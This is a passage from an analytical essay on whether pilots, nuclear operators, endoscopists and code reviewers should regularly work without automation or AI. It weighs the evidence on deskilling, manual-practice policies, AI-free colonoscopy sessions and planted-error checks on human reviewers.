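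O'Hara and Higgins describe all the nuclear systems as operator-commanded, which makes them adaptable automation, but their own account includes some exceptions. The General Electric system returns to manual operation by itself after a major disturbance, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor. This gives operators more to do just when they are likely to be busiest, but the designers presumably preferred that to automation acting in conditions it was not built for. Because the return to manual control comes after something has gone wrong, it can't prepare operators to notice the problem.

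The closest plan to a manual period came from NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactors. Its original design allowed up to 12 reactors of 50 megawatts each in one plant. Six licensed operators would run them all from a single control room, which required a lot of automation to keep the workload manageable. When O'Hara and Higgins visited in 2016, NuScale planned to have operators periodically do normally automated tasks by hand to maintain their skills. O'Hara and Higgins don't report how often, or for which tasks.

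To keep operators involved, NuScale's designers also divided the automated start-up of a reactor into several sequences. Operators had to check that each sequence had worked correctly before starting the next. They also had to approve, change or reject the automation's recommendations for adjusting the boron concentration in the reactor coolant, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. Such checkpoints require regular attention without returning the whole task to manual control. They might reduce complacency, but people can approve a wrong recommendation even after checking it, as many did in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

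The later documents suggest that the plan for manual periods is still undecided. In its concept of operations, NuScale (2016) left manual control to the operators' judgement. They could choose to share control with the automation or take over from it, and would step in when it had failed or no longer suited the conditions. In *Human Factors Engineering*, part of the NRC's safety evaluation of the original design, staff accepted that NuScale had good reasons for using more automation than other US plants. They did not review a training programme or operating procedures, because whoever applies to build and run a plant must supply those.

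The same applies to NuScale's newer design, the US460. NuScale leaves the plant applicant to describe and schedule initial training and requalification, the training that licensed operators must repeat. The NRC found the design process sound but noted that the human factors design was not yet complete. Any schedule of manual periods would therefore probably first appear in a particular plant's training programme or procedures. No NuScale plant is operating yet, so the idea has not been tested in service.

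### Manual flying

Airline pilots come closest to using manual periods in everyday work, because they can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand for part of a flight. Regulators have encouraged this for more than a decade. In 2013, after finding an increase in manual handling errors in flight data, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued SAFO 13002, a safety alert that asked airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. The agency suggested that airlines let pilots fly by hand when their workload is low and include manual flying in training.

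The FAA followed this in 2017 with SAFO 17007, which urged airlines to adopt training and policies that develop and maintain pilots' manual proficiency. In 2022, it published *Flightpath Management*, an advisory circular with broader guidance on how pilots should control the aircraft, with and without automation. All three documents are advisory, so the amount of hand flying still depends on the airline, the pilot and the conditions.

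An airline's policy can also discourage manual flying. In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on regular flights. The board recommended that the airline provide more manual flying in training and in service. This judgement comes from the investigation of one accident and doesn't show that airlines with more permissive policies have fewer accidents.

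These policies are meant to maintain manual flying skill, not to make pilots better at noticing the autopilot's mistakes afterwards. The FAA suggested hand flying during quiet periods, which makes sense for practice but may not reduce complacency, because hand flying in a quiet period might not improve monitoring in a busy one, when people are most likely to miss failures.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills pilots lose by having 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map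 display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising instrument failures.

Pilots' performance on those mental tasks was related to how often their thoughts wandered while the automation was flying. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising. A policy that has pilots disconnect the autopilot but leave the map and the computer's guidance on therefore gives them practice at steering, which was mostly intact, and little practice at the weaker skills. But the link with wandering thoughts is tentative, because a correlation among 16 people has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, and it doesn't show whether the wandering thoughts or the poor performance came first.

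A larger study suggests that steering can deteriorate too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, following the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights and so get less practice, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience. The two studies are compatible if pilots lose some precision before they lose basic control.

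Recent practice is a plausible cause of that difference, but the pilots did not get their amount of practice at random. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also fly different aircraft and schedules, and may differ in other ways. A controlled test would assign similar pilots to different amounts of manual flying for several months, then test them all in the same simulator. To measure complacency as well as skill, it would also need to include automation failures for the pilots to notice.

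Manual-flying policies show that large organisations can routinely return a safety-critical task to people. Pilots choose times when weather and traffic permit manual flying, and a second pilot monitors them. Nuclear plant operators or helicopter pilots might not have such opportunities. The policies therefore show more about whether manual periods are practical than about whether they restore attention.

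### Why field comparisons are rare

Serious failures of well-tested automation are too rare for an ordinary comparison of adaptive and fixed allocation. An airline testing whether manual periods raise the detection of autopilot failures from 30% to 60%, about the size of the early laboratory gap, would need to observe about 42 failures in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. Laboratory software that misses two malfunctions every ten minutes would produce 42 failures in three and a half hours. If a real autopilot failed in a way that pilots had to notice once every 10,000 flight hours, each group would need 420,000 hours. Together, the two groups would need a year of flying by 280 aircraft, at 3,000 hours each.

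If manual periods raised detection only from 35% to 50%, the airline would need about 170 failures per group, or roughly 1,100 aircraft for a year. It would also have to know about every failure, including harmless ones that the pilots missed and that may never have been reported.

Certification usually tests whether a design is good enough, not whether it is better than another, so it doesn't fill the gap. In NuScale's tests of its original control room, trained operators handled normal and emergency events in a simulator for seven weeks, and NRC staff watched for two of those weeks. A separate test of the proposed crew size included emergencies at several reactors at once. NRC staff concluded that the operators completed their tasks, kept track of the plant and had a manageable workload. This is useful evidence that the design works, but no second group worked with a different division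 of tasks, and NuScale had no obvious reason to build and test one.

Adaptive allocation also gives designers more to test. If three tasks can each be manual or automated, there are eight possible arrangements, compared with one in a fixed design, and 24 ways to switch a single task. Designers can forbid some arrangements or allow only one task to switch, but they still have to show that people notice each permitted switch and know what they are now responsible for.

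People who do safety-critical work also depend on predictable procedures. O'Hara and Higgins note that designers can train operators for a limited set of arrangements defined in advance, but not for every arrangement that a flexible system might produce. In a crew, changing one person's tasks can change what the others have to do. An organisation might therefore accept scheduled, announced manual periods but reject a system that starts them whenever a measurement crosses a threshold. In a field trial, the organisation would also have to let two groups work differently for months.

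Nuclear comparisons are even harder because they lack a good baseline. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority notes in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) that much of what is known about human reliability in nuclear plants comes from manual operation in control rooms dedicated to one reactor. That evidence can't show how often someone supervising 12 mostly automated reactors would miss a failure, with or without manual periods.

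A mixed design could avoid some of these difficulties. An airline could randomly assign volunteers to different schedules of manual flying on ordinary flights, then measure their skill and failure detection during the simulator sessions they already attend. The manual periods would take place during real work, and the experimenters could still simulate as many failures as they needed. To detect an effect of half a standard deviation, the airline would need about 64 pilots in each group. It would also have to keep the simulated failures secret, because pilots who expect a test are likely to watch more carefully than on an ordinary flight.

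## Should clinicians regularly work without AI assistance?

Hospitals can switch an aid on for some patients and off for others, then count what doctors find with and without it. This comparison would be very hard to make in an airliner or a nuclear plant. Several clinics have made it with software that looks for polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist, the doctor guiding the camera, decides whether to remove it.

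In 2025, researchers reported that experienced endoscopists in Poland found fewer growths when working without AI after they had started using it. Some commentators then suggested that doctors should regularly work without AI. The evidence for doing so is weak, because two later studies did not find the same decline and none of the three studies tested whether AI-free sessions would prevent it.

A session without AI resembles a manual period, but an endoscopist who uses AI never hands over the task. When software monitors a pilot's gauges, the pilot is no longer expected to monitor them himself. An endoscopist with AI still has to guide the camera and look for polyps, so she gets some practice at every examination.

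### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give endoscopists time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience.

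The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

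Detection fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. But endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, after AI was introduced as before (0.063 and 0.062 per examination). The loss was mostly in less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial drop in them.

### What else could have lowered detection

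A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each bowel inspection took, so they couldn't check whether endoscopists were hurrying.

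The patients may also have differed. The later group was slightly younger, which lowers detection, but included more men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for both, but could adjust only partly for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown for 37% of patients. They also acknowledge that the two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

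Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients examined with AI, more than on AI-free days in the same months but less than the 28.4% before anyone had the software. A heavier workload or different patients would lower detection on both kinds of day, which is what happened. Deskilling could produce the same pattern if the software made up for only about half of the lost skill. A comparison with centres that never adopted AI could have settled this, because their rates would also have fallen if the cause was something other than AI.

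After their centres introduced AI, endoscopists still did nearly half of their examinations (648 of 1,382) without it. If AI did weaken their skills, it did so even though they regularly worked unaided. The loss might have been greater if they had used AI every day, but no centre in the study did.

### Two studies that found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI software, while they used it, and after they lost it. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The seven less experienced ones did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The software helped the less experienced group while they used it, but neither group was significantly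 better or worse afterwards than at the start.

In the Norwegian study, the experienced group's odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a smaller loss would be consistent with both studies.

The Norwegian researchers also ignored polyps under 5 mm, and small polyps probably accounted for much of the Polish decline. Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that they tested endoscopists after the software had been removed, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. The Polish loss might therefore be a temporary effect that disappears once people stop using AI. If so, isolated AI-free days may be too short to restore detection, and a break of several weeks might work better. Neither study compared these two approaches.

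In a Japanese hospital, AI was available in half of the endoscopy rooms for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, report that adenoma detection without AI did not decline. The 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) examined 4,712 patients, matched on background characteristics. Endoscopists who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced continued to improve in examinations without it, while the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that over three years, ordinary experience could hide a loss of skill. Still, the study shows that endoscopists can alternate between AI and unaided work for years without a visible decline.

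Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that endoscopists in the same data found more invasive cancers without the software than with it. They suggest that the software's boxes may draw attention away from serious growths to trivial ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers report 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. They attribute the gap to small numbers and unmeasured differences between the patients, since the cancers averaged two centimetres across and endoscopists were unlikely to need software to spot them. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 25. For high-grade adenomas, the last stage before cancer, the counts were nearly equal, 79 and 72, so the evidence that AI distracts endoscopists is weak.

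### Has anyone tested AI-free sessions?

None of these studies compared regular AI-free sessions with continuous use of AI. The Polish and Japanese endoscopists all alternated between working with and without AI, and the Norwegian ones used the software throughout one phase and not at all in the next. Research on remedies is probably at a very early stage, because it is still unclear whether clinicians lose skills by using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

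A proper test would randomly assign endoscopists, rather than patients, to continuous AI or to a schedule with AI-free days. After several months, everyone would work without AI for a while, and the researchers would compare the two groups' detection rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the Polish one, each group would need about 820 examinations. It would need considerably more in practice, because detection rates vary widely between endoscopists, from 12% to 46% in the first Norwegian phase. Budzyń and colleagues also call for randomised trials, in which each endoscopist would work under both conditions.

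Doctors in training need to be studied separately, because they might never acquire skills that experienced doctors already have. The closest evidence here comes from the less experienced Norwegian doctors, whose detection rate after the software was removed was, if anything, slightly higher than at the start. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all of them gained experience during the study. They had also done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so the study doesn't show what happens to people who learn with AI from their first day.

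### What doctors and professional bodies recommend

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These concerns do not show that clinicians are losing skills, but they help explain why the Polish result drew so much attention. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, experts responded by calling for performance monitoring, training, and regular practice without AI.

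The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy did not go that far. Its position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, published by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues in December 2025, advises clinics to monitor detection rates before, during and after they introduce AI. In the vote on this advice, 92% of the experts agreed. If results get worse, clinics may consider withdrawing the software. Mori and colleagues also suggest that a "washout period" without AI might be needed to measure how AI has affected endoscopists, not to maintain their skill. They found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence, so all their advice rests on expert opinion. Yuichi Mori, who led the statement, also took part in both the Polish and the Norwegian studies.

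*Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training* (Lei, Marlicz and colleagues, 2026) argues against withholding AI from trainees. It compares AI with scope guides, which show the position of the instrument inside the body. Trainees learn to combine the guide with what they see and feel, and can adapt when it is missing. The paper instead recommends using simulated cases to teach trainees how to respond to uncertain or wrong AI suggestions. It also cites a cohort study in which endoscopists who had trained with AI later detected more than those who had trained conventionally. The comparison with scope guides is reasonable, but unlike a scope guide, a detection system does part of the looking for the trainee.

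Whether lost skill matters depends on how long people will need it. Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* quotes two doctors who disagree on this. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, notes that new technology has made many medical skills obsolete without harm. But Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, says AI needs long-term human supervision. An algorithm trained on data from one period may perform worse as conditions change, so someone has to be able to notice the decline.

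Ahmad's argument is the better reason for preserving skill, but rules alone can't preserve it. In February 2026, Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine approved a resolution that requires human supervision of AI, leaves the final decision to the doctor and forbids punishing doctors who reject the software's advice. GZH's *A mão que sabia ver e desaprendeu* (2026), a newspaper column, objects that such a rule gives doctors the right to disagree with the machine but not the competence, which comes from practice. That is true, but it doesn't show that the practice has to be without AI, or that an occasional AI-free day is enough.

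### What an AI-free session costs patients

Clinicians working without AI miss some of what the software would have helped them find. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of patients with AI, compared with 31.9% before they used it. If they examined 1,000 patients and worked without AI in one session out of five, they would find such polyps in about 64 of the 200 patients in those sessions, instead of 79. About 15 patients would therefore leave with a polyp that AI would have helped to find.

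In general, the number of such patients per 1,000 is

1,000 × s × (p₁ − p₀)

where s is the share of sessions without AI, and p₁ and p₀ are the detection rates with and without it. The table applies this to several estimates of what AI adds. The first comes from a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite.

| Source of the estimate | Gain from AI, in percentage points | Patients with a missed finding per 1,000, if 1 session in 10 is AI-free | If 1 session in 5 is AI-free |
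|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials | 8.1 | 8 | 16 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced endoscopists | 7.6 | 8 | 15 |
| Budzyń and colleagues, same months with and without AI | About 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced endoscopists | None | None | None |

The figures count patients rather than growths, so they miss any extra polyps that AI may find in patients who already have one. The Norwegian comparison is between successive phases, so it isn't randomised. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the endoscopists in them may have become worse at working unaided. Even if they are right, the trials still provide the relevant estimate of how much detection would fall on AI-free days at a clinic that already uses AI, since its endoscopists would be equally affected.

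How much patients lose when clinicians work without AI also depends on who is working and when. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a conference abstract, reports a secondary analysis of 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital, in which AI helped only early in the day. In an endoscopist's first three examinations, the detection rate was 49.9% with AI and 39.4% without it. In later examinations, the rates were 39.9% and 40.9%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, patients would lose almost nothing if endoscopists worked without AI late in the day. Patients would also lose little if experienced endoscopists worked without AI, although these endoscopists may gain the least from doing so.

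Most of the growths that clinicians would miss without AI would be small. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, found that the extra adenomas detected with AI were mainly tiny, and that detection of advanced adenomas was similar with and without AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that AI leads endoscopists to remove 11 to 39% more polyps that could never have become cancer, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that it prevents cancers or deaths.

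A conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network is more favourable to AI. In the AI era, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% in the period before AI. If AI caused the whole difference, making one session in five AI-free would lead to one extra cancer per 5,000 patients. But this study also compares two periods, so it has the same weakness as the Polish study.

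The uncertainty about AI's benefit also makes AI-free sessions ethically acceptable for now. Doctors in the Polish trial could examine patients without AI, and without asking for their consent, partly because colonoscopies with and without AI were both routine care. If a trial showed that AI prevents cancers, clinics would find it much harder to justify withholding it to preserve doctors' skills.

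Preserving skill for software breakdowns is not enough to justify the findings missed in AI-free sessions. Suppose the AI is unavailable for one examination in 100, and AI-free sessions completely prevent a loss of six percentage points like the Polish one. The sessions would then save 0.6 findings per 1,000 patients during breakdowns but lose 16 by the first estimate in the table. To break even, they would also have to help endoscopists find polyps in about two more patients per 100 when the AI is on, which nobody has shown.

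Some clinicians can practise working unaided without depriving patients of the AI's help. A radiologist can read a scan and record an opinion before switching the AI on, and the only drawback is the radiologist's extra time. Budzyń and colleagues mention such methods, which they call cognitive forcing techniques, as a possible remedy for deskilling. They are harder to use in colonoscopy, because the endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel a second time with the software on.

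### Finding polyps and catching the software's mistakes

Nearly all of this evidence is about how well doctors work without AI. Supervising AI also requires noticing its mistakes, and a doctor could be good at one of these skills and bad at the other, as participants in the cockpit experiments were.

The two abilities overlap in colonoscopy. The software can only mark polyps that the camera shows, so an endoscopist who inspects the bowel carelessly will miss some even with AI. An AI-free session might remind her to look behind the folds, but it would give her no practice at spotting polyps the software fails to mark or at rejecting boxes it draws around normal tissue.

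Two experiments that Budzyń and colleagues cite come closer to measuring complacency. In one, endoscopists' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when software was also looking for polyps. In the other, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) had non-experts search synthetic images made to resemble breast screening images. When participants knew that a computer would mark suspicious spots afterwards, they looked over significantly less of each image beforehand, but they did not miss significantly more of the targets that the computer left unmarked. These effects depend on people having the aid or expecting it, so a test with the AI permanently switched off could easily miss them.

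A clinic could directly measure how well endoscopists supervise the AI by recording examinations done with it and having other endoscopists search the recordings for polyps the software missed. The share of these polyps that the original endoscopist caught would correspond to the failure detection rate in the cockpit experiments. Comparing that share between doctors who have AI-free sessions and doctors who don't would show whether unaided work makes them better supervisors, which the adenoma detection rate on AI-free days can't show.

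## Should analysts and reviewers of AI output regularly work without AI?

An endoscopist who switches off the AI still does the same examination, but a programmer who reviews AI-written code, or an intelligence analyst who checks AI summaries of foreign news reports, has to write the code or summary instead of checking it. Doing this regularly may preserve their ability to produce the work themselves. It may not make them better at catching the AI's mistakes, and the main experiments on generative AI don't test whether it does.

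### Writing and checking

In the cockpit experiments, the manual period gave people practice at watching the gauges, which was also their task afterwards. A programmer who writes code by hand for a day practises designing and building it, but reads little of anyone else's work. The day may remind her how such code goes wrong, but that benefit is less direct.

Reviewing code is in some ways easier than watching gauges, because a proposed change (a pull request) waits until someone approves it, whereas a gauge malfunction in the experiments disappeared after ten seconds. But errors in code can be harder to spot than an off-centre pointer, because faulty code can run and do nearly the right thing.

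An employer also has to decide which AI to remove, because reviewers now use AI too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review, and 39% to 46% had it draft comments that they then checked or edited. Only 1% had never reviewed with AI. If the employer removes the reviewer's assistant, she checks AI-written code without AI help, which is closer to a pilot's period of manual control than writing the code herself would be.

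### Withholding the AI, hiding its answer, planting errors

An employer withholding AI from some cases should pick them at random, because people would probably choose the easy ones. The programmer writes the change, or the analyst drafts the summary from the original reports, without AI. A colleague then reviews the work alongside an AI version of the same task, and the employer records how long each version took and what mistakes it contained. The worker gets practice at the task but not at reviewing, and the employer gets a fair comparison between person and machine. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating periods of work with and without AI, based on general research about practice and a decline in skill that it reports among its own participants.

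Hiding the AI's answer at first is less disruptive than having analysts work without AI. The analyst records her judgement of a case and how sure she is, and only then sees the AI's conclusion. She can keep or change her judgement, and the employer stores both the first and final versions. Suppose she judges 150 of 200 cases correctly on her own, then corrects 20 mistakes and abandons 10 correct judgements after seeing the AI's answers. Her final score is 160, so the AI helped overall, but it also misled her in 10 cases.

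Radiologists can also read scans before seeing the AI's verdict. This method works when the AI gives a verdict that a person can reach independently. A reviewer of AI-written code has to see the code, but she can finish her own comments before reading an automated reviewer's, or write down which tests the change should pass before opening it.

Planting errors leaves the job as it is and changes what passes through it:

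1. The employer builds a bank of realistic errors, ideally copied from mistakes the AI has made before.
2. Software inserts them at random into the ordinary stream of work, with a marker that the reviewer can't see.
3. The reviewer approves or rejects each item as usual.
4. The software tells her straight away whether the item was a test, and removes it before it can reach anyone else.
5. The employer counts the planted errors she caught and missed, and the sound items she wrongly rejected.

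Without the fourth step, a planted bug that the reviewer missed would end up in the product. The method resembles training in which people see an aid fail, except that the failures continue during real work.

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers gave programming students AI code containing deliberate bugs. Students reported practising how to read, trace and repair plausible programs. These self-reports don't show how many more bugs the students would find in later work.

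### Planted threats at airports

Airports have planted errors for years through threat image projection, in which software in the X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a prohibited item to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, the software displays a message reporting the miss. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says that the UK's aviation security programme regulates the use of TIP for cabin baggage. QinetiQ has supported the British scheme for over 20 years and lists greater motivation, vigilance and familiarity with threats among the benefits, but these are a supplier's claims.

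Better evidence supports the reasoning behind the method. People become less ready to report a target they rarely see, and planting makes targets more common. The signal detection calculation used earlier for the gauges gives a rough idea of the effect on code review. Suppose one AI-written change in 50 has a serious error, the reviewer catches 35% of them, and planting doubles the number of errors in the changes she reviews. An ideal observer would then catch about 48%. In 1,000 genuine changes, that observer would catch roughly three more real errors and wrongly question roughly 12 more sound changes. Real reviewers would probably adjust less.

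Whether planted items improve the detection of real threats is much harder to show, because real threats are rare and nobody counts the ones that get through. A high score on planted images may also mean that screeners have learned what planted images look like, which won't help them find real threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes three giveaways. The software may place an item so that it appears to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, tilt it at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag so that it appears to float, or distort it unrealistically.

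Planted bugs could have giveaways too, such as a different programming style or a mistake that reviewers have seen before. An employer could check by asking a few reviewers to tell planted bugs from real ones. If they do better than chance, the scores are unreliable.

Scoring individuals also takes many planted errors, as it would with the gauges. If a reviewer catches 70% of them, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 81 planted errors. A reviewer who checks 40 changes a month, one in 20 of them planted, would need more than three years to see that many. A team of 20 would see them in about two months, so the method is much better suited to measuring teams than to ranking individuals.

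The EU also limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. An employer could set a similar limit more easily than it could schedule AI-free days, but it would have little basis for choosing the number of minutes.

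### Experiments that took generative AI away

Several research teams have given people generative AI, then tested them without it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), high-school pupils in Turkey practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints but not answers, or no AI. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, the ordinary chatbot helped pupils solve 48% more practice problems and the hint version 127% more. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

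Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers, mostly junior engineers, who were learning an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). They completed two tasks with or without an AI assistant and then took a quiz. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had adults solve fraction problems, some with AI, then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems.

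*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the reviewer's situation. In it, 54 computing students built a small web game. One group used an agent that edited their code directly, and could accept or reject each edit. The comparison group used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the code themselves. Both groups then answered questions about their own code.

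Not all results are unfavourable to AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a Berlin trial in which 334 university students read economics texts. One group had an AI tutor throughout, another got the tutor only after reading for ten minutes without it, and a third had only the texts.

| Study | Result without AI, compared with people who had not used it |
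|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Exam scores 17% lower after the ordinary chatbot, with the harm largely gone after the hint version |
| Shen and Tamkin | 50% on the quiz, against 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 57% of problems solved, against 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, replication | 71% solved, against 77% |
| Balepur and colleagues | Understanding of their own code lower by more than 0.8 standard deviations, compared with the snippet group |
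| Berlin trial, tutor throughout | 0.34 standard deviations higher |
| Berlin trial, tutor after ten minutes | 0.13 higher, not significant |

The first result from Liu and colleagues is probably too large. They excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but AI users could pass that test with the AI's help, so weaker people stayed in the AI group. The replication used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

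How people used the AI seems to matter a good deal. In the replication, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, those who asked the AI about concepts scored at least 65% and those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that later performance was more closely linked to how much of their own reasoning people did than to how often they asked for help. But people chose how to use the AI in all three studies, so the results may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

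If that pattern is causal, employers could keep people thinking without removing the tool. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback designed to make people reflect on their own thinking reduced how much they offloaded to an AI assistant. Of these approaches, the closest to hiding the AI's answer is the one used with the Berlin group that read alone for ten minutes, and that group gained nothing detectable from the delay. But if the three groups were equal in size, the trial could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it can't show that the delay hurt either.

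All these experiments measure learning, understanding or unaided performance. None counts how many of an AI's errors people catch while supervising it. The quiz by Shen and Tamkin comes nearest because it included debugging, where Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial, says the gap was largest. Finding a bug in a quiz about a new library uses part of a reviewer's skill, but the quiz doesn't test whether people look for errors without being asked, which complacent people fail to do.

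*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes testing skill at verifying AI output separately from unaided performance. It also summarises a verification study in which AI help immediately improved people's accuracy, but their accuracy on new items just after using it declined over several weeks. That decline is a reason for concern about people who check claims for a living, but it doesn't show that periods without AI would help. None of the experiments in the table tested this by alternating assisted and unassisted work.

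### Twice the code, about the same attention

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI, and analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

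Much of the extra code went through without close human review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Because there were more changes overall, the number with a human comment still grew by about two thirds, but only by about a tenth per reviewer.

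Open-source projects show a similar pattern. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations. Regular contributors' typical code output rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the others. The same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code would have put the rate at 35%.

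This looks more like stretched attention than complacency about AI in particular. Comparing changes by the same author in the same month and adjusting for size, he and colleagues even found that AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but that measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet. The company's figures also can't show what share of errors its reviewers catch, though planting errors for them to find could.

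At this volume, AI-free days reduce output less than one might expect. He and colleagues estimate that AI itself multiplied output by about 1.46, while the raw increase was 2.09 times. If a developer works without AI one day in ten and returns to her old speed on those days, she loses between 3% and 5% of her output, or about 1.4 to 2.3 changes a month. The company could probably absorb that loss, since review was delaying it more than writing was.

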